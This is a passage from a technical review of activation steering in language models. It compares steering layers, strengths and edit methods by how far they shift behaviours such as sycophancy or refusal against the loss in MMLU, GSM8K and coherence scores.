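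The loss in general capability also depended on the model. Four of Mistral's five settings stayed within the 1-point budget, but none of Llama 2's three did. MMLU often set the limit in Llama 3.1, and HellaSwag often did in the other three models, so an experimenter who checked only MMLU would have accepted stronger pushes than the budget allowed.

An important limitation of these frontiers for choosing layers is that Raj fixed the layer before measuring capability. A layer could be chosen for its gain at a multiplier of 2, and the budget might then rule out that multiplier. Another layer in the window might have moved the behaviour further within 3 points of loss, but Raj did not measure capability at that layer.

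A further experiment by Raj does compare depths at equal strength. Raj steered one behaviour and measured the other six at seven depths, from 25% to 75% of the network. The length of each added steering vector was 20% of the typical length of the residual stream at its layer. The other behaviours changed by an average of about 3.6 points at 42% depth and 0.6 to 1.6 points at the other six depths. In a 32-layer model, 42% is layer 13, the layer Raj's search chose most often in the three models of that size. The depth that gave the largest intended effects in those models was therefore also the depth with the most spillover.

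### Comparing layers at equal cost

A ranking by behaviour alone can pick the wrong layer. Suppose an experimenter tries two strengths at each of two layers. Layer X changes the behaviour by 20 points for a loss of 2 points on MMLU, and by 30 for a loss of 6. Layer Y changes it by 20 points for a loss of 1, and by 26 for a loss of 2. The best available change depends on the acceptable loss:

| Acceptable loss on MMLU | Layer X | Layer Y | Better layer |
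|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | None | 20 | Y |
| 2 points | 20 | 26 | Y |
| 6 points | 30 | 26 | X |

An ordinary sweep would choose layer X because its behaviour change of 30 points is the highest. But if general capability can fall by no more than 2 points, layer Y gives 6 points more behaviour change than X. Of the settings tested, X is better only if a loss of 6 points is acceptable. If X's effect rises linearly with capability loss between its two settings, it would overtake Y's 26 points at a loss of about 4.4 points, unless a stronger edit at Y also gave more.

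Comparing the layers at their weaker settings wouldn't settle the matter either. Both change the behaviour by 20 points there and differ only in their loss on MMLU.

If each edit changes the outcome on about 5% of questions and the errors are independent, the experimenter needs about 4,000 questions per layer to distinguish a loss of 1 point from a loss of 2, with the difference at twice its standard error. Raj used 1,500 MMLU questions for selection, which is enough to reject a layer that loses 6 points but not to rank two good ones.

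KL divergence on unrelated prompts could serve as a measure of capability loss that takes less compute. Sadeghi and Becker used it to compare directions, and it could also be used to compare layers, by adjusting the strength at each layer until the divergence is equal. Raj's control experiment shows that such matching is practical. Raj scaled random vectors until their divergence on 48 prompts about other behaviours was within 10% of the real vector's, which succeeded in 95% of attempts. The random vectors moved the target behaviour by 1.4 points or less on average in every model, compared with 8 to 17 points for the real ones. Two edits that disrupt the model equally can therefore differ greatly in how much they change the target behaviour. However, like the KL condition in the refusal rule, matching divergence can miss losses on capability tests.

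### Traits, coherence and MMLU by depth

The most direct evidence on how cost varies with depth comes from a weight edit. Perin, Boscaini and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free Task Vectors for LLM Behavioral Control*, turn a steering vector into a lasting change to the matrices that write attention's output to the residual stream. With $\bar s$ for the steering vector scaled to length 1, each selected matrix becomes

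$$W' = W + \alpha\, \bar s\, k^{\top}$$

The vector $k$ combines the input directions that $W$ responds to, with signs chosen so that a typical input produces a push towards the trait. Its length equals the overall size of $W$ (the square root of the sum of its squared entries). A strength of 0.05 therefore changes every matrix by 5% of its size, which removes one source of bias when comparing layers.

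To compare depths, Perin and colleagues divided Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct into separate blocks of four layers, edited one block at a time and varied the strength. They measured the target trait and the coherence of the answers with a language model as judge, and general knowledge with MMLU. The three measures followed different patterns:

| Layers edited | Effect on the trait | Coherence of answers | MMLU |
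|---|---|---|---|
| Early | Weaker | Less damage | Most damage |
| Middle | Strongest | Most damage | Less damage |
| Last | A second, smaller rise | Damage rises again | Well preserved |

Early layers look like a poor choice, because edits there produced less of the trait and lowered MMLU the most. Choosing between middle and late layers is harder. MMLU alone gives little reason to avoid the late layers, but edits there lowered coherence ratings.

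The MMLU pattern may occur because an early edit changes the input to almost the whole network, including the early-to-middle layers that causal tracing has linked to recalling facts. Perin and colleagues did not test this explanation. The pattern also comes from one model and one kind of edit, so it may not hold for vectors added at run time.

In some blocks, raising the strength past a certain point lowered coherence further without producing much more of the trait. A sweep at one high strength could therefore make a good block look bad, because it would measure coherence at a higher strength than was needed to produce the trait.

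Editing middle and later layers can leave general capability almost unchanged. To increase humour, Perin and colleagues edited layers 14 to 19 of Llama and layers 16 to 23 of the 28-layer Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The models' humour scores, out of 100, rose from almost zero to 79 and 88, while their MMLU and GSM8K scores each fell by less than half a point or rose slightly. The later range in Qwen fits Raj's finding that every behaviour in that model steered best at layers 17 to 19.

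The kind of edit also affects how much general capability is lost at a given layer. Perin and colleagues applied both their weight edit and ordinary steering at layer 16 of Llama, over a range of strengths. The weight edit preserved more MMLU accuracy for the same amount of the trait, whether they added the steering vector after the whole layer or only to the attention output. Applying the weight edit to the feed-forward matrices instead of the attention matrices gave weaker control and less coherent text. A layer with a poor trade-off between trait control and general capability under one kind of edit may therefore have a better one under another.

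### Reasoning models

Kortukov and colleagues varied steering strength at two or three layers in each of four reasoning models, for six behaviours including refusal, sycophancy and a preference for immediate rewards. They scaled each difference-in-means vector to the length of the average activation, then multiplied it by values from −1.5 to 1.5 in steps of 0.5. They measured damage as the share of responses from which they couldn't extract an answer because the model had not followed the required format.

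| Model | Layers tested | Layer used for the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 15, 20 and 25 of 32 | 15 |
| Qwen3-14B | 20 and 32 of 40 | 20 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 20 and 21 of 24 | 20 |
| QwQ-32B | 32 and 50 of 64 | 32 |

Layer 15 was chosen in the DeepSeek model because it did best on steering and output quality taken together. In three of the four models, the chosen layer was near the middle and the rejected ones were later. So few layers were tested that the best one may well not be among them.

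Steering gpt-oss-20b on refusal, wealth seeking and prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in a document) broke nearly all the outputs. Both layers tested were in the last fifth of the network. Even the smallest steering vector was half as long as the average activation, compared with 20% of the residual stream's length in Raj's experiment on spillover. An earlier layer or a smaller vector might have worked.

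To compare methods, Kortukov and colleagues took the strongest push that made fewer than 10% more responses unusable. This compares the methods at a roughly equal loss of capability, but format failures are a coarse measure of that loss. In the DeepSeek model, even pushes within this limit raised the output's perplexity in 9 of 12 cases.

The other method in that comparison changes behaviour without editing activations. The model generates ten candidates for each sentence, and a probe selects the one most likely to lead to the desired behaviour. In Qwen3-14B, this moved the rate of choosing immediate rewards from 26% down to 4% or up to 77%, and no response failed the format check. In the DeepSeek model, it raised perplexity in only 1 of 12 cases. Much of the damage from steering therefore seems to come from editing activations, since behaviour can change a great deal without it. The disadvantage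 is that the model has to generate ten sentences for every one it keeps.

### Coherence in open-ended answers

In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) considered text quality when choosing a layer. They gave Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct system prompts that told it to be dishonest or dismissive, then steered it back towards honesty or compassion. At each layer and strength, a language model scored free-text answers from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence. They chose the layer and strength with the highest trait score among those that kept at least 90% of the coherence of an unsteered model with a well-meaning prompt.

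Honesty peaked around layer 26 of 80 and compassion at layer 29, both about a third of the way through the network. Jalal-Kamali had used layer 40 in the same model for clarifying questions. At the chosen settings, honesty reached about 62 to 77 and compassion about 71 to 78, depending on the steering method, while coherence stayed between 87 and 95.

The simplest of their three methods adds the same vector to every token. For compassion, its coherence fell severely beyond layer 30 at high strengths, so the best layer was right beside a range where the text broke down. Adaptive methods avoided much of this by leaving some tokens alone. One of them, Steer-to-Mirror-Projection, measures a token's component $\rho$ along the steering direction and compares it with a boundary $m$ that a classifier has learned. With $\hat v$ for the direction scaled to length 1, it applies

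$$h' = h + 2\alpha(m - \rho)\,\hat v \quad \text{if } \rho < m$$

and otherwise does nothing. If $m$ is 5 and $\alpha$ is 1, a token with a component of 2 moves to 8, one with 4.5 moves to 5.5, and one with 6 stays where it is. The push is therefore largest where the activation is furthest from the desired side.

At the settings chosen for coherence, adding the vector to every token still lowered scores on all three capability tests, which were MMLU, MT-Bench (multi-turn conversations) and AlpacaEval (general instructions). The mirror method preserved capability best. A related method, which moves every token below the boundary to one target value, reduced Llama's capability when steering it towards honesty. Herbster and colleagues attribute this to ordinary text, such as MMLU questions, which lay near or below the honesty boundary, so the method shifted it unnecessarily. As with the overlap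 problem in ablation, the position of ordinary text determines how much the edit disturbs it.

### What the usual tests miss

Multiple-choice tests are insensitive to damage that builds up over a long answer, because the model only has to choose one letter. In Perin and colleagues' results for ordinary steering, combining three vectors to suppress malice, hallucination and sycophancy in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct lowered MMLU only from 71.8% to 70.6%, which an experimenter allowing a 2-point drop would have accepted. On GSM8K, where the model has to write out several steps, accuracy fell from 78.5% to 6.2%.

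Raj found a milder version of the same problem. The settings chosen under the 3-point budget lowered GSM8K scores by 10.2 points on average and raised perplexity on Wikipedia text by 6.6%. Neither test had been used to choose the settings. Only 14 of the 56 individual losses on GSM8K were statistically clear, but each setting was tested on just 64 questions, so a real loss of 10 points could easily go undetected.

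The effect on free-text behaviour was uneven too. A language model that didn't know which answers came from a steered model rated how strongly each one showed the behaviour, from 0 to 4:

| Behaviour | Steered away from it | Unsteered | Steered towards it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
| Hallucination | 2.08 | 1.86 | 2.08 |

Only sycophancy changed as intended when steered in either direction. In Llama 3.1, steering away from refusal produced answers that did not finish within 4,096 tokens on 7 of 24 prompts. Steering towards hallucination did the same on 5 of 24. A frontier based on multiple-choice questions can therefore overstate the behaviour change and understate the loss of general capability.

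Even a free-text test can miss damage if it stops after one reply. Herbster and colleagues ran conversations of 5 and 10 turns. Adding the same vector to every token produced the most repeated sentences and phrases, and in the compassion conversations the replies became less coherent from turn to turn. The mirror method produced the least repetition. Unsteered models also repeat themselves more as a conversation gets longer, so a fair test needs them as a baseline.

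MMLU may make late layers look safer to edit than they are. In Perin and colleagues' sweep, late edits left MMLU scores almost intact but damaged coherence. If an edit near the output mainly distorts the choice of words, it could spoil a paragraph without changing which letter the model picks on a multiple-choice question.

Averages can also hide losses. If an edit leaves two test scores unchanged and lowers a third by 6 points, the average loss is 2 points, which is within a 3-point limit. Raj's rule uses the worst of the three results, so it would reject the edit. The same can happen within a single test. If MMLU's 57 subjects count equally, a fall of 30 points in one of them lowers the overall score by about half a point.

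*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) proposes reporting side effects separately for language quality, general capability, and safety and reliability, at each steering strength in a method's range. It compares the steered and unsteered models on the same prompts, and checks, among other things, whether responses still address the instruction. To choose layers this way, an experimenter would compare these losses across layers and would have to decide which ones matter for the intended use.

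### Whether the layer still matters once strength is tuned

If layers differ mainly because some receive too strong a push, tuning the strength separately at each layer might remove most of the differences. Raj's results give this idea some support. Across the 56 settings under the 3-point budget, the push's length relative to the residual stream had a rank correlation of 0.82 with the rise in the model's average loss on Wikipedia text and 0.57 with the loss on GSM8K. But the chosen layers within each model were at most four apart, so these results provide little evidence about how the effect on general capability differs between distant layers.

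Other results suggest that tuning the strength doesn't remove the differences between layers. Hundia and colleagues tuned the strength at each layer and checked fluency, but some layers still raised hallucination in Llama far more than others. Kortukov and colleagues scaled their vectors to the activations and tried the same multipliers at each layer, and still preferred layer 15 to layers 20 and 25. Perin and colleagues tested several strengths and found that the middle layers produced the trait most strongly.

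It seems that tuning matters more than the choice between neighbouring layers, while the choice between distant regions of the network still matters after tuning. Adaptive strength appears to widen the range of good layers further. Herbster and colleagues report that their adaptive methods worked well across more layers and strengths than adding one fixed vector, which gave much worse results after small changes to the layer or strength.

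None of these studies compared every layer at the same measured loss of capability, so the size of the remaining advantage is unknown. Raj's selection sets contain 4,418 capability questions, so testing eight non-zero strengths for each behaviour takes 35,344 steered evaluations at one layer and would take 318,096 across all nine layers of the window. Measuring capability only at the three layers with the largest behaviour change would take 106,032, and would be enough to detect a case like layers X and Y if both are among the three.
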